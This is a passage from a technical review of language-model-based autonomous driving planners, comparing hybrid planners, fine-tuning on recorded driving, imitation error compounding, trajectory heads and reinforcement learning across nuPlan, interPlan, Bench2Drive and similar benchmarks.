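| **All scenes** | **42** | **53** | **48** | **40** |

With Llama-7B, the planner set a new best score on interPlan. The same three language models scored only 16 to 22 when Hallgarten and colleagues fine-tuned them to write waypoints, so having PDM-Closed plan the path helped a great deal. The choice of language model also mattered, since GPT-3.5 made the system worse than PDM-Closed alone. GPT-3.5 was the best at construction sites, but it lowered the score for edging around parked vehicles to 25, from 74 with PDM-Closed alone.

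The ranking of the models is fragile because, with 80 scenes, Llama-7B's five-point lead over Llama-13B is only four successful drives. Hallgarten and colleagues say that the 13B model often made questionable decisions, which led to collisions or slower progress, but these results don't show that smaller models drive better in general.

In the 30 lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed never reached the required lane and never crashed. With a language model, the car reached the lane in 43% to 47% of the scenes but crashed in 13% to 23%, or four to seven scenes. In the pedestrian scenes, the language models made no difference to the score, even though "stop and wait" was one of the available behaviours.

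Wagner and colleagues found that stated actions are usually better than written coordinates, but the models' decisions still had two weaknesses in the failed scenes. First, the planner sometimes kept switching between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic, and ended up stuck behind the obstacle. Either choice might have been reasonable, but overtaking takes several seconds and the model chose again every second. Second, decisions often contradicted the model's own analysis of the situation.

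### What safety checks and scene descriptions contribute

A program can catch some bad decisions by simulating them first. *PlanAgent* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) adds such a check to a planner that uses GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Every two seconds, GPT-4V receives an overhead picture of the surroundings and a short text about the nearby lanes and vehicles. It answers questions about the scene, chooses a manoeuvre, and writes code that sets up an IDM planner, the car-following method inside PDM-Closed. The code specifies a centre line, the vehicle to follow, a speed limit, and limits on acceleration and braking.

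PlanAgent then simulates the result briefly. If the predicted score is below 0.75, GPT-4V tries again, up to three attempts. If all of them fail, the car uses the last attempt, whereas LLM-ASSIST uses the attempt with the best predicted score.

On Val14, PlanAgent scored 93.26 in non-reactive traffic and 92.75 in reactive traffic, about a point above PDM-Closed. The differences were larger on Test14-hard, a collection of more difficult nuPlan scenes:

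| Planner, on Test14-hard | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PlanAgent with GPT-4V | 72.5 | 76.8 |
| Without the safety check | 69.8 | 74.1 |
| Without the map picture and lane description | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| With LLaVA-7B instead of GPT-4V | 67.7 | 72.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Plain IDM | 56.2 | 62.3 |

The safety check adds 2.7 points in each setting, which is about a third of PlanAgent's advantage over PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic and more than the entire advantage in reactive traffic. Zheng and colleagues highlight that PlanAgent also beats PDM-Closed with three open models. It does so in non-reactive traffic, but all three versions score below PDM-Closed in reactive traffic.

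Plain IDM is arguably the fairer baseline, because PlanAgent's language model configures an IDM planner. Even without the safety check, PlanAgent beats IDM by 14 points in non-reactive traffic and 12 in reactive traffic, so the model's choices of lane and settings may be quite valuable. But the system still scores about 68 and 72 with a much weaker model, or with much less information about the scene. This suggests a large part of the improvement doesn't require a good understanding of the scene. Running PlanAgent's software with fixed settings and no language model would show how large that part is.

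The written reasoning made a modest difference. Removing the questions about the scene lowered the score by 2.4 points in non-reactive traffic and 1.6 in reactive traffic. Removing the step in which GPT-4V chooses a manoeuvre lowered it by 1.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. Having the model decide every two seconds scored about a point higher than every three seconds and 0.7 points higher than every second. Constantly reconsidering may therefore be slightly harmful here too, though differences this small are weak evidence.

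Better prompt wording had a larger effect in *DualAD* (Wang, Kaufeld and Betz, 2024). In this system, a conventional planner chooses the path and speed, and the language model suggests a maximum speed between 0 and 15 m/s. The suggestion is used only if it is lower than the planner's speed, so the language model can only slow the car down.

DualAD's text encoder, a set of fixed rules, calculates where each road user is relative to the planned path and adds a description to the raw numbers. For example, it describes a vehicle at (29.8, −0.0) as "29.8 meters ahead and directly in line with the ego". Other phrases indicate whether a road user is moving towards the planned path or away from it. The encoder does some of the geometry that is difficult for language models, but it leaves out the lanes and the rest of the map.

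Wang and colleagues tested the encoder with GPT-4o on ten difficult scenes in reactive traffic, using two conventional planners, plain IDM and Lattice-IDM. Lattice-IDM adds a search over possible paths.

| Version | IDM | Lattice-IDM |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o with raw numbers | 18.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o with the text encoder | 31.9 | 44.9 |

The encoder accounts for about half of the total gain with IDM, but only a sixth with Lattice-IDM. In non-reactive traffic, it raised the score by 5.7 points with Lattice-IDM and lowered it by one with IDM. With only ten scenes, turning one failed drive into a success can add ten points, so the encoder's true effect could be much larger or smaller. GLM-4-Flash, a cheaper model, broke the required output format in 10% to 30% of simulations, depending on the setup, which made those runs fail.

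### How much of the driving the language model does

The argument for these hybrid systems is that they drive well with untuned models, but one can object, as with LLM-ASSIST, that most of the score comes from the conventional planner.

DualAD is the most direct test of this objection, because Wang and colleagues added a language model to three conventional planners of different quality. The scores below are for Hard-55, a set of 55 difficult nuPlan scenes. The language model was GLM-4-Flash, except with the Frenetix planner in reactive traffic, where it was GPT-4o.

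| Conventional planner | Non-reactive, alone → with language model | Reactive, alone → with language model |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 50.1 → 49.4 | 34.6 → 40.3 |
| Lattice-IDM | 52.4 → 60.3 | 39.8 → 57.3 |
| Frenetix | 78.8 → 75.6 | 77.8 → 77.9 |

In reactive traffic, adding a language model to Lattice-IDM raised the score by 18 points, but replacing Lattice-IDM with Frenetix raised it by 38 without any language model. Frenetix generates many drivable paths and picks the best by comfort, progress and collision risk. Adding GPT-4o to Frenetix barely helped, and adding GLM-4-Flash lowered its score by three points in non-reactive traffic. Wang and colleagues suggest that Frenetix may already do much of what the language model adds, or that the scenes may not be hard enough to show a difference. Another possible reason is that a speed cap is of little use to a planner that already slows down when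 it should.

The comparison with PDM-Closed is less informative. Hard-55 contains the scenes in which IDM scored worst, and PDM-Closed is built on IDM, so the two probably share some weaknesses. A second set, Super-Hard-24, contains PDM-Closed's worst scenes out of about 2,000. PDM-Closed scores 8 there in reactive traffic, while the learned planner Urban Driver scores 41, even though PDM-Closed is far better in ordinary scenes. DualAD's score of 46 with Lattice-IDM is therefore not good evidence that it drives better than PDM-Closed in general.

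interPlan provides the best counterexample to the objection. PDM-Closed scores 0 at accidents because it waits behind the crashed cars, whereas the hybrid with Llama-7B scores 20, so the language model's decisions probably got the car past in a couple of the ten scenes. But the hybrid also gives PDM-Closed options it didn't have before, including lane changes, and a much simpler program might choose among them just as well.

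One planner in Hallgarten and colleagues' results comes close to testing this. IDM+MOBIL combines IDM with a fixed rule for deciding when a lane change is safe. In the lane-change scenes, it reached the required lane 52% of the time and avoided collisions 80% of the time, about as good as the language models on both counts. It scored 0 in the accident scenes and 31 overall, so it doesn't replace everything the language model does. The comparison is also imperfect because IDM+MOBIL lacks PDM-Closed's search. Still, since a fixed rule did about as well, the lane changes alone aren't evidence of common sense.

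The objection is strongest for ordinary traffic, where a good conventional planner leaves little to improve. In unusual scenes, the language model sometimes makes a useful decision. But it also causes crashes and delays that the conventional planner would have avoided, and even a sound path planner can't correct a decision that ignores the scene.

All these closed-loop results come from models released by 2024. Current models may make better decisions, and Wagner and colleagues' results suggest that they still do better when they don't have to write the path. Speed is also an obstacle. PlanAgent needs a new decision every two seconds, but GPT-4V took 5.6 seconds per call, so the system works only because the simulator pauses during each call.

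Developers of a hybrid planner can measure the language model's contribution with two extra runs. In the first, the conventional planner drives alone. In the second, it has the same additional options and safety check as the hybrid, but a simple rule chooses among the options. If the language model doesn't clearly outperform the rule, the rule is the better choice because it is faster and its decisions don't vary at random.

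## Fine-tuning on recorded human driving

Fine-tuning makes a language model much better at predicting what a human driver did next. In the best-known comparison, from 2023, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 0.84 metres after fine-tuning, and 3.17 metres when it was given examples in the prompt instead. It is much less clear whether fine-tuning makes a model good at driving. When other researchers tried nearly the same method in closed loop, the planner mostly kept going in the direction the car was already facing.

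### Turning driving logs into training examples

Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. Mao and colleagues used nuScenes scene descriptions as the prompts, and program-written reasoning and the human driver's recorded waypoints as the answers. They then sent the examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The method needs no hand labeling, so it works with any driving log that includes object positions.

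Newer projects use language models to write the reasoning. For *Poutine* (2025), a planner based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the labelling model was given the path the human driver went on to take. Its explanations should therefore fit the trajectory better than Mao and colleagues' do, but they draw on hindsight the planner won't have on the road. In *Impromptu VLA*, Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B for most of their labels, then had people accept, reject or correct each one.

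Reasoning before answering may not improve the trajectories much. *Dash2Sim* (2026) describes fine-tuning a driving model called OneVL on 3,732 scenes with roadworks. Versions that reasoned first did about as well as one that gave only the answer, and the gain the paper highlights is a drop in average error from 0.808 to 0.804 metres. This was an open-loop result for one model, but it suggests that a developer can start without reasoning labels and add them later if people need to inspect the output.

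### Predicting tokens or regressing coordinates

Most learned planners train by regression, which means adjusting numerical outputs to bring them closer to the recorded values. Mao and colleagues give the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i} \big( |x_i - \hat{x}_i| + |y_i - \hat{y}_i| \big),$$

where $(\hat{x}_i, \hat{y}_i)$ is the human driver's position at waypoint $i$. An error of two metres costs twice as much as an error of one. GPT-Driver instead uses next-token loss, which depends only on the probability of each correct token, not on how far off a wrong number is. It also gives the reasoning tokens the same weight as the coordinates, although only the coordinates move the car.

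Mao and colleagues' results don't support their argument that regression is imprecise for distant waypoints because it has to handle values from 0 to over 50 metres at once. GPT-Driver's advantage over UniAD shrinks from 0.21 metres after one second to 0.13 after three, when it should grow if they were right. VAD, which is trained by regression, is more accurate than GPT-Driver over all three time spans.

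A better argument for tokens is that there is often more than one good path. If a van blocks the middle of a wide road, half of all drivers might pass two metres to its left and half two metres to its right. A planner trained to minimise squared error learns to aim for the average of the two paths, which leads into the van. With the absolute error in the formula above, every position between the two paths has the same expected error, so the planner can still learn to aim for the van. A model trained on tokens can give each side a probability of one half and then pick one, but it may pick the other side when it replans a tenth of a second later.

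In a given example, both losses treat only the recorded option as acceptable. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* points out that the recorded trajectory is only one of several acceptable futures, so imitation can penalize safe alternatives. Neither loss accounts for collisions or road edges.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains with the sum of two losses, squared error on the car's controls and next-token loss on the written reasoning.

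Token-by-token training also doesn't teach the model to continue from its own errors. The model predicts each token after seeing the correct ones before it, so it learns to place the fourth waypoint after three human waypoints. On the road, it has to continue from its own first three, which may be slightly wrong. *Poutine* reduces this problem by having the model write only five waypoints, one second apart. A smooth curve through them gives the positions in between, at four per second.

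### GPT-3.5 with examples and with fine-tuning

Mao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on GPT-3.5. The errors follow the UniAD convention, so each is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at one specific moment.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five examples in the prompt | 2.41 m | 3.11 m | 4.00 m | 3.17 m | 5.30% |
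| Fine-tuned | 0.27 m | 0.74 m | 1.52 m | 0.84 m | 0.44% |

Fine-tuning reduced the error to about a quarter and the collisions to about a twelfth. This comparison is much cleaner than most because it used the same model, scenes and scoring. It doesn't measure the gain over a zero-shot model, since Mao and colleagues say only that simple prompting didn't work and give no score.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than a car that simply continues straight ahead at its current speed, even after allowing for the different conventions. If a plan has the right direction but the wrong constant speed, its error triples between one and three seconds. GPT-3.5's error grew by only two-thirds, so much of it was already there in the first second. Some of the plans may have started in the wrong place or copied numbers from an example, which would be more a failure to handle the task format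 than a failure to predict traffic.

GPT-3.5 could fit only five examples in its prompt, while fine-tuning used the nuScenes training set, which has tens of thousands of annotated moments. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the comparison cannot show how well a 2026 model would do with several hundred examples in its prompt.

Mao and colleagues also reduced the amount of training data and compared GPT-Driver with UniAD, giving both the same detected objects and predicted movements:

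| Share of training scenes | UniAD, L2 error | GPT-Driver, L2 error | UniAD, collisions | GPT-Driver, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.37 m | 1.89 m | 6.86% | 1.24% |
| 10% | 1.80 m | 1.20 m | 1.31% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 1.42 m | 1.01 m | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| 100% | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 0.31% | 0.44% |

One per cent of the training data is about seven scenes of 20 seconds each. GPT-Driver learned a lot from them, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the language model's ability to generalize. With at least half the data, however, UniAD had fewer collisions, though GPT-Driver's L2 error was still lower.

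GPT-Driver's early advantage may instead come from the car's speed and recent path, which its prompt includes. In Li and colleagues' test, a version of UniAD that received the car's motion data had an error of 0.46 metres, almost the same as GPT-Driver's 0.44 by the same convention. Nobody has repeated the 1% experiment with that version of UniAD, so it is unclear how much of GPT-Driver's early advantage comes from language pretraining.

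### The same method in closed loop

Mao and colleagues left closed-loop testing to future work. Hallgarten and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on interPlan, their benchmark of altered nuPlan scenes. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, Llama-13B and GPT-3.5 with three passes over 600 ordinary nuPlan scenes. They used GPT-Driver's prompt with small changes, listing the lanes on the route instead of giving a command such as "RIGHT" and requesting eight seconds of waypoints instead of three.

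| Planner | Obstacles and pedestrians, average of five scene types | Lane change, light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-7B | 0 | 29 | 64 | 37 | 16 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-13B | 0 | 31 | 64 | 38 | 17 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0 | 64 | 41 | 69 | 22 |
| Plain IDM | 13 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | 30 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 42 |

The fine-tuned models scored zero in every type of scene with an obstacle or a pedestrian. All their points came from the lane-change scenes, though none reached the required lane. Hallgarten and colleagues report that the models varied the car's speed but kept its heading constant. In the lane-change scenes, the two Llama planners crashed about a third of the time. GPT-3.5 never crashed in those scenes, so it scored about the same there as IDM, which only follows its lane.

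Hallgarten and colleagues didn't test the same models without fine-tuning, so it's unclear from their scores whether fine-tuning helped. Several differences from GPT-Driver could explain the poor result.

Lack of data is one possible explanation. If each of the 600 scenes supplied one training example, the models were trained on more examples than GPT-Driver was with 1% of nuScenes, but far fewer than with 10%. Even so, more data alone might not have been enough. Five learned planners without a language model, trained on nuPlan's large training set, scored between 4 and 25 on interPlan, and the fine-tuned language models beat three of them.

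The altered scenes are also harder than anything in the training data. This difficulty clearly matters for the five learned planners, which scored between 50 and 75 on the ordinary scenes of Val14. But it is a weak explanation for the constant heading, because a car that never turns would also fail at the first bend of an ordinary road. A Val14 score for the fine-tuned language models would have helped to test this explanation.

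The longer plan may have diverted training from the waypoints that affect the driving. An eight-second plan at two waypoints per second has 16 waypoints, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, or four waypoints. The other 12 in each training answer had no effect on the driving but counted just as much in the loss.

The most specific explanation is that the prompt may not have shown that the route turned. In nuScenes, the "RIGHT" command comes from the car's recorded future movement, so it indicates an upcoming turn. A list of lanes does so only if the prompt also describes their shape. If the prompt left this out, continuing straight was a reasonable guess. This would explain the constant heading better than a lack of data does, but Hallgarten and colleagues did not test it.

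The results may be compatible, since a model that mostly continues straight ahead could have a low L2 error on nuScenes and still fail on interPlan. GPT-Driver does plan turns, but its average error is weak evidence of how well it would hold a lane.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop performance improved along with open-loop performance in one family of models that differed mainly in size. According to the paper, studies that found no such link compared models with different designs and training objectives. L2 error may therefore be useful for comparing successive versions of one planner, even though it is a poor way to compare GPT-Driver with UniAD.

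### Why imitation errors compound

PDM-Open's drift off the road in nuPlan is an example of a general problem with imitation. Once a planner's small mistakes have moved the car away from where human drivers go, the situation is unfamiliar and the planner is likely to make larger mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose that the planner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, in situations that the human reached, and that a bad step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps,

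$$J(\text{planner}) \le J(\text{human}) + T^2 \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. One factor of $T$ arises because the first mistake can happen at any step. The other arises because, in the worst case, every step after it is bad too.

A nuPlan scene has about 150 planning steps. A planner that makes a mistake once in every thousand steps averages 0.15 bad steps per scene if it always recovers immediately, and about 11 if it never recovers. Doubling the scene's length doubles the first figure to 0.3 but nearly quadruples the second to 41. Never recovering is the worst case, so a planner that usually recovers will do much better.

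Errors in the car's position grow in the same way. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and its planner makes ten plans a second, each pointing 0.1 degrees to the left of the car's current heading. In an open-loop test, every plan starts from the human driver's heading, so the error after three seconds is only 5 centimetres. In closed loop, each plan adds another 0.1 degrees to the error left by the previous ones. The car is 0.8 metres off course after three seconds and 2.2 metres after five, which puts it partly in the next lane. A good planner would use the lane markings to steer back. The planners in Hallgarten and colleagues' test held a constant heading, so they could not correct such an error.

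*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in current driving models by checking whether a planned position two seconds ahead stayed within a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, 2–3% of plans from a model called garage missed the corridor when the car started from the human driver's positions, compared with 12% when garage drove by itself.

They also moved the car slightly as it entered junctions that three models normally handled. Shifting it 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. Turning it by 4 degrees towards the more vulnerable side caused failures in 22 of 88 turns. In another test, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of them, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction fixed 3. Small heading errors were therefore a major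 cause of the failures, but they don't explain about half of them.

Gao and colleagues tested AutoVLA, which Hu and colleagues class as a language model that writes its actions as tokens. AutoVLA scores 89.5 on NAVSIM, where its earlier mistakes don't affect the situations it faces later. In three closed-loop simulators, it completed 19%, 13% and 42% of turns, while the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. It also had trouble on straight roads, so compounding errors at junctions are only part of the problem.

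The standard remedy is to train the planner on situations that its own driving leads to. In DAgger, the planner drives, and a teacher labels what it should have done at each point. Gao and colleagues applied this method to a small lane-keeping model from the open-source project openpilot, which is not a language model. Training on recorded driving raised the share of turns it completed from 19% to 51%, and further training in simulation raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the final figure by 9 percentage points. *Lao Siji* (2026) also adapts openpilot's model and reports that closed-loop training scored 0.32 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than training on logs alone.

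Adding artificial mistakes to the recorded data is simpler but may not work as well. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off course and trained the model to return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, while a version trained for just as long without the new data recovered from 14. But it was no better at completing ordinary turns on any of the three simulators.

### Larger datasets since 2025

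Later projects have fine-tuned newer models on much more data. Chi and colleagues selected about 80,000 clips of unusual situations, such as roadworks, animals and unclear road edges, from eight public datasets. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 80% of the clips and tested them on the rest. The average error over four seconds fell from 6.62 to 0.69 metres for the 3B model and from 5.74 to 0.54 metres for the 7B model.

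These improvements are large, but the untuned model's error depends heavily on the test. After three seconds, the untuned 7B model was 6.64 metres off in Chi and colleagues' test, while *AutoDrive-R²* (2025) reports 2.92 metres for the same model on Waymo's data. The scenes and prompts differ, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning how to respond to the prompt rather than how to drive.

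Chi and colleagues' extra data made little difference on nuScenes. The 3B model's error was 0.34 metres after fine-tuning on nuScenes alone and 0.30 metres when it trained on the 80,000 clips first. Ego-MLP, which has no information about other road users, has an error of 0.35 metres.

Chi and colleagues also quote results for Waymo's EMMA, which has an error of 0.32 metres when it starts from a pretrained model and 0.37 metres when it starts from random weights. With enough driving data, pretraining therefore matters little for this measure. It could still matter in rare situations, which have little effect on the average.

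The fine-tuned model compares more favorably with older planners in closed-loop tests, although it still crashed in most runs. Chi and colleagues used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts the car on a collision course with a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The 3B model crashed in 72.5% of runs after training on nuScenes alone and in 65.5% with the extra clips. The older planners UniAD and VAD crashed in 88.6% and 92.5% of runs, respectively.

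Variety in the training data seems to matter. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports a 59.4% collision rate for a 7B model trained on several datasets. It also reports that further tuning on the smaller nuScenes dataset made the model generalize less well in closed-loop driving. Narrow fine-tuning can also erode a model's general knowledge, which is the reason for using a language model.

### Closed-loop tests before and after fine-tuning

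Few tests show how fine-tuning changes closed-loop driving, because researchers usually compare one fine-tuned model with another. Chi and colleagues did not run the untuned Qwen model in NeuroNCAP. *TrajWAM* (2026) describes training on 226,656 examples and driving all 220 Bench2Drive routes, but its four main variants start from a model that had already learned to write waypoints. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a fine-tuned language model on nuPlan, but that model chooses actions such as slowing down or changing lanes, and a separate planner draws the path. A search in December 2026 found no closed-loop test of the same language model writing driving trajectories before and after fine-tuning.

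The nearest match to this topic is *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which includes 100 driving scenarios in CARLA. Qwen3-VL-8B received a front view, an overhead view and directions, and it output control signals instead of a trajectory. Its score, apparently out of 100, rose from 0.9 to 8.0 after fine-tuning on questions about traffic scenes, with no examples of driving.

Fine-tuning raised the score, but the reason is unclear. Training only on questions about distances and object locations raised it to 4.9, questions about counting and relative positions raised it to 5.2, and questions about what other road users would do next raised it to 4.6. The gains were similar even though the questions differed, which suggests a common cause, such as the model getting used to traffic images or to giving short, precise answers. Choosing a different model had a bigger effect than fine-tuning, since Gemma-3-27B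 scored 12.6 with no extra training, though all of these scores are very low.

*EgoPathBench* (2026) reports a better-controlled test from robot navigation. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on 31,852 examples of paths raised its success rate on the same 50 simulated tasks by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 30 points. At each step, the model saw a new image with numbered waypoints, and a controller moved the robot up to 0.6 metres before the next decision. Planning among marked points at that pace is much easier than writing coordinates for a moving car. The fine-tuned model still did worse than Astra, a much more capable general model with no task-specific training, on two of the benchmark's single-image path measures.

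## Adding a trajectory head and training it by trial in simulation

Many recent planners use the language model to process images and instructions, and attach a trajectory head that outputs waypoints as numbers instead of text. Some developers then train the head further by testing its plans in simulation and rewarding the good ones. Both changes raise driving scores, but as the head does more of the driving, it becomes harder to tell what the language model contributes.

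Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoMoT* that text is a weak training signal for coordinates. It is also slow, because a language model generates one token at a time and every token takes a pass through the whole network. The 50 waypoints that *Qwen-Drive-1.0* outputs contain 150 numbers, counting the headings. At three tokens per number, writing them as text would take 450 passes, not counting the commas and brackets. A trajectory head produces all the waypoints together in one pass or a handful.

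### How a head produces waypoints

At most layers of a language model, each token has a key, which indicates what kind of information it holds, and a value, which contains the information. Other tokens compare their own queries with the keys and take a weighted average of the values. This operation is called attention, and a trajectory head can take part in it. In AutoMoT, each layer of the head computes

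$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K_{\text{scene}} \,\|\, K_{\text{act}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{scene}} \,\|\, V_{\text{act}}].$$

The queries $Q$ and the keys and values marked "act" come from the head, and the keys and values marked "scene" come from the language model. The symbol $\|$ joins the two sets, and $d$ is the length of a key. The head can therefore use the model's internal representation of the scene without waiting for the model to describe it in words.

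The simplest kind of head uses regression. AutoMoT's outputs six waypoints, half a second apart, and 20 points that trace the shape of the route. Training reduces the absolute distance between these points and the recorded ones. But the head can learn to aim between two good paths, as with the van in the middle of the road. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research group that publishes open driving models, describes the same problem at forks, where the averaged path runs between the lanes.

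Diffusion and flow-matching heads avoid this by starting from random numbers and turning them into a trajectory step by step. Qwen-Drive-1.0 uses flow matching. During training, its head receives a blend of noise $\tau_0$ and the human driver's trajectory $\tau_1$,

$$\tau_t = (1-t)\,\tau_0 + t\,\tau_1,$$

and learns to predict the human trajectory from the blend. To make a plan, it starts from pure noise and takes ten steps. At each step it predicts the finished trajectory, $\hat{\tau}_1$, and moves part of the way towards it:

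$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\hat{\tau}_1 - \tau}{10-k}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, 9.$$

The first step covers a tenth of the distance, and the last covers all that remains.

Suppose human drivers pass the van exactly two metres to its left or right, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of one metre. From a starting point half a metre to the right, a perfectly trained head first predicts the average, which is the van's position. The point moves only a tenth of the way there, so it stays on the right. The prediction is then 0.2 metres to the right at the second step, 1.0 at the fourth and 2.0 by the sixth, so the car passes safely. A point that starts on the left ends up on the left. The side still depends on chance, so a planner that draws new noise for every plan could switch sides from one plan to the next.

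Qwen-Drive-1.0 also adds two small penalties to the training loss. These penalties compare the differences between successive waypoints with those in the human trajectory. Unlike next-token loss, they discourage jitter and abrupt changes in acceleration.

### AutoMoT on Bench2Drive

AutoMoT combines a large head with Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model that is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights. The head, which Huang and colleagues call the action expert, has about 1.6 billion parameters and learns to drive from scratch. It has its own camera input and receives lidar data. Besides the waypoints, it predicts a high-level action, such as slowing down, for each of the next three seconds. An optional diffusion module then refines the trajectory, starting from a slightly disturbed version of the head's output instead of pure noise.

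The table gives closed-loop results on Bench2Drive for planners that all learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator.

| Planner | Uses a language model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT with diffusion refinement | Yes | 89.42 | 74.09% |
| AutoMoT | Yes | 87.34 | 70.00% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 84.21 | 67.27% |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 78.84 | 57.73% |
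| SpaceDrive+ | Yes | 78.02 | 55.11% |
| DiffusionDrive | No | 77.68 | 57.72% |

AutoMoT can drive in this simulator, which no untuned model has been shown to do. But TransFuser++, which has no language model, does almost as well. AutoMoT succeeds on six more of the 220 routes, or 15 more with the diffusion module. The training data may matter as much as the language model. Planners in the same comparison that learned from a different expert driver, Think2Drive, scored at most 78.04 with a language model and 71.36 without one.

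Huang and colleagues tested the value of language pretraining by replacing Qwen3-VL-4B with a network of the same design with random weights, then training the whole system to plan. On nuScenes, the average L2 error rose from 0.32 to 0.36 metres. The gap is about the same as for Waymo's EMMA, but L2 error on nuScenes is too weak a measure to show how much pretraining helps driving. A closed-loop comparison would be more useful, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

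### What tuning does to the language model

Freezing the language model preserves what it has already learned. To find out how much of this tuning would erase, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two sets of driving questions: LingoQA, which covers traffic scenes, and the counterfactual part of OmniDrive, which covers the consequences of possible trajectories. They then tested it on both sets and on general questions about images.

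| Test | What it covers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | Understanding traffic scenes | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| OmniDrive | Counterfactual planning | 18.2 | 67.8 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| FigureQA | Reading charts | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| TallyQA | Counting objects | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| InfographicVQA | Reading infographics | 89.3 | 50.2 |
| VizWiz | Questions from blind people about their photos | 75.6 | 50.2 |

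Huang and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model already understands traffic scenes well enough, but that fine-tuning is essential for planning. The LingoQA result fits the claim about understanding. The claim about planning is less certain, because the model answered the OmniDrive questions in words instead of producing a trajectory, and some of the 50-point gain may come from learning the expected style of answer. They also give no driving score for the tuned model, while AutoMoT drives well with the untuned one. Their results are better evidence for training a trajectory head than for tuning the language model behind it.

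An ablation in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* supports the same conclusion. The Qwen Team trained the same kind of head on three versions of its language model and scored the plans on Waymo's dataset of rare situations. The rater feedback score was 7.88 with the general model, 7.91 after training it on driving questions and 7.96 after also training it on three-dimensional perception. The general model therefore already contained nearly everything the head could use, at least for this open-loop test.

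The loss of general ability is avoidable. About 31% of the examples in Qwen-Drive-1.0's main language training came from general image-and-text data, and its average on ten tests of knowledge and recognition fell only from 67.4 to 66.4. On five tests of spatial understanding, its average rose from 53.0 to 54.0. Its score on CountQA, a counting test, fell from 35.9 to 31.7, a much smaller drop than in AutoMoT's test.

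Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's driving model, is a more extreme case. It averaged 14.7 on the same ten tests, whereas Cosmos-Reason2, the family of general models it is built on, scored between 47 and 61. Part of the gap is probably because Alpamayo 1.5 didn't always follow the question format. It answered one multiple-choice question with an object code that wasn't among the options. Such failures may not matter for a planner that only has to drive, but they do if the language model is used for its general knowledge or also has to answer passengers' questions.

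### Reinforcement learning against safety rewards

A head trained on recorded driving learns only to copy one trajectory per scene. In reinforcement learning, the head generates its own trajectories, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score can take collisions and road edges into account.

The Qwen Team first trained its head on about 2.83 million recorded examples, then applied reinforcement learning to the head alone. For each scene, the system generates eight trajectories, which differ because the language model writes a different explanation for each and because the last three of the ten flow-matching steps include some randomness. Independent noise at each waypoint would only make the path jittery, so the random changes are smooth bends and shifts, typically about 1.7 metres lengthwise and a quarter of a metre sideways per step.

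Each trajectory's reward $R_i$ is then compared with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of trajectories with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for the rest. If seven of the eight score 0.9 and one leaves the road and scores 0, the seven get +0.38 each and the bad one gets −2.65, so the strongest lesson is to avoid that path. If all eight are equally good or equally bad, the head learns nothing from the scene.

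The reward is the benchmark's own score for NAVSIM scenes and the rater feedback score for Waymo scenes. All scenes also have a reward for staying close to the human driver's path. Training without this second reward raised the rater score on the Waymo training scenes from 8.45 to 8.68, but it also raised the average distance from the human driver's path over five seconds from 1.27 to 2.24 metres.

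The table compares the planner before and after reinforcement learning. The closed-loop results come from AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and generates new camera images as the car moves. Its score is the average distance driven between incidents such as close encounters.

| Test | Measure | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, held-out scenes (open loop) | Rater feedback score | 7.78 | 7.91 |
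| Physical AI AV, held-out clips (open loop) | Average error over 5 s | 1.23 m | 1.27 m |
| NAVSIM (one simulated plan) | PDMS | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| AlpaSim (closed loop) | Left the road | 24% | 12% |
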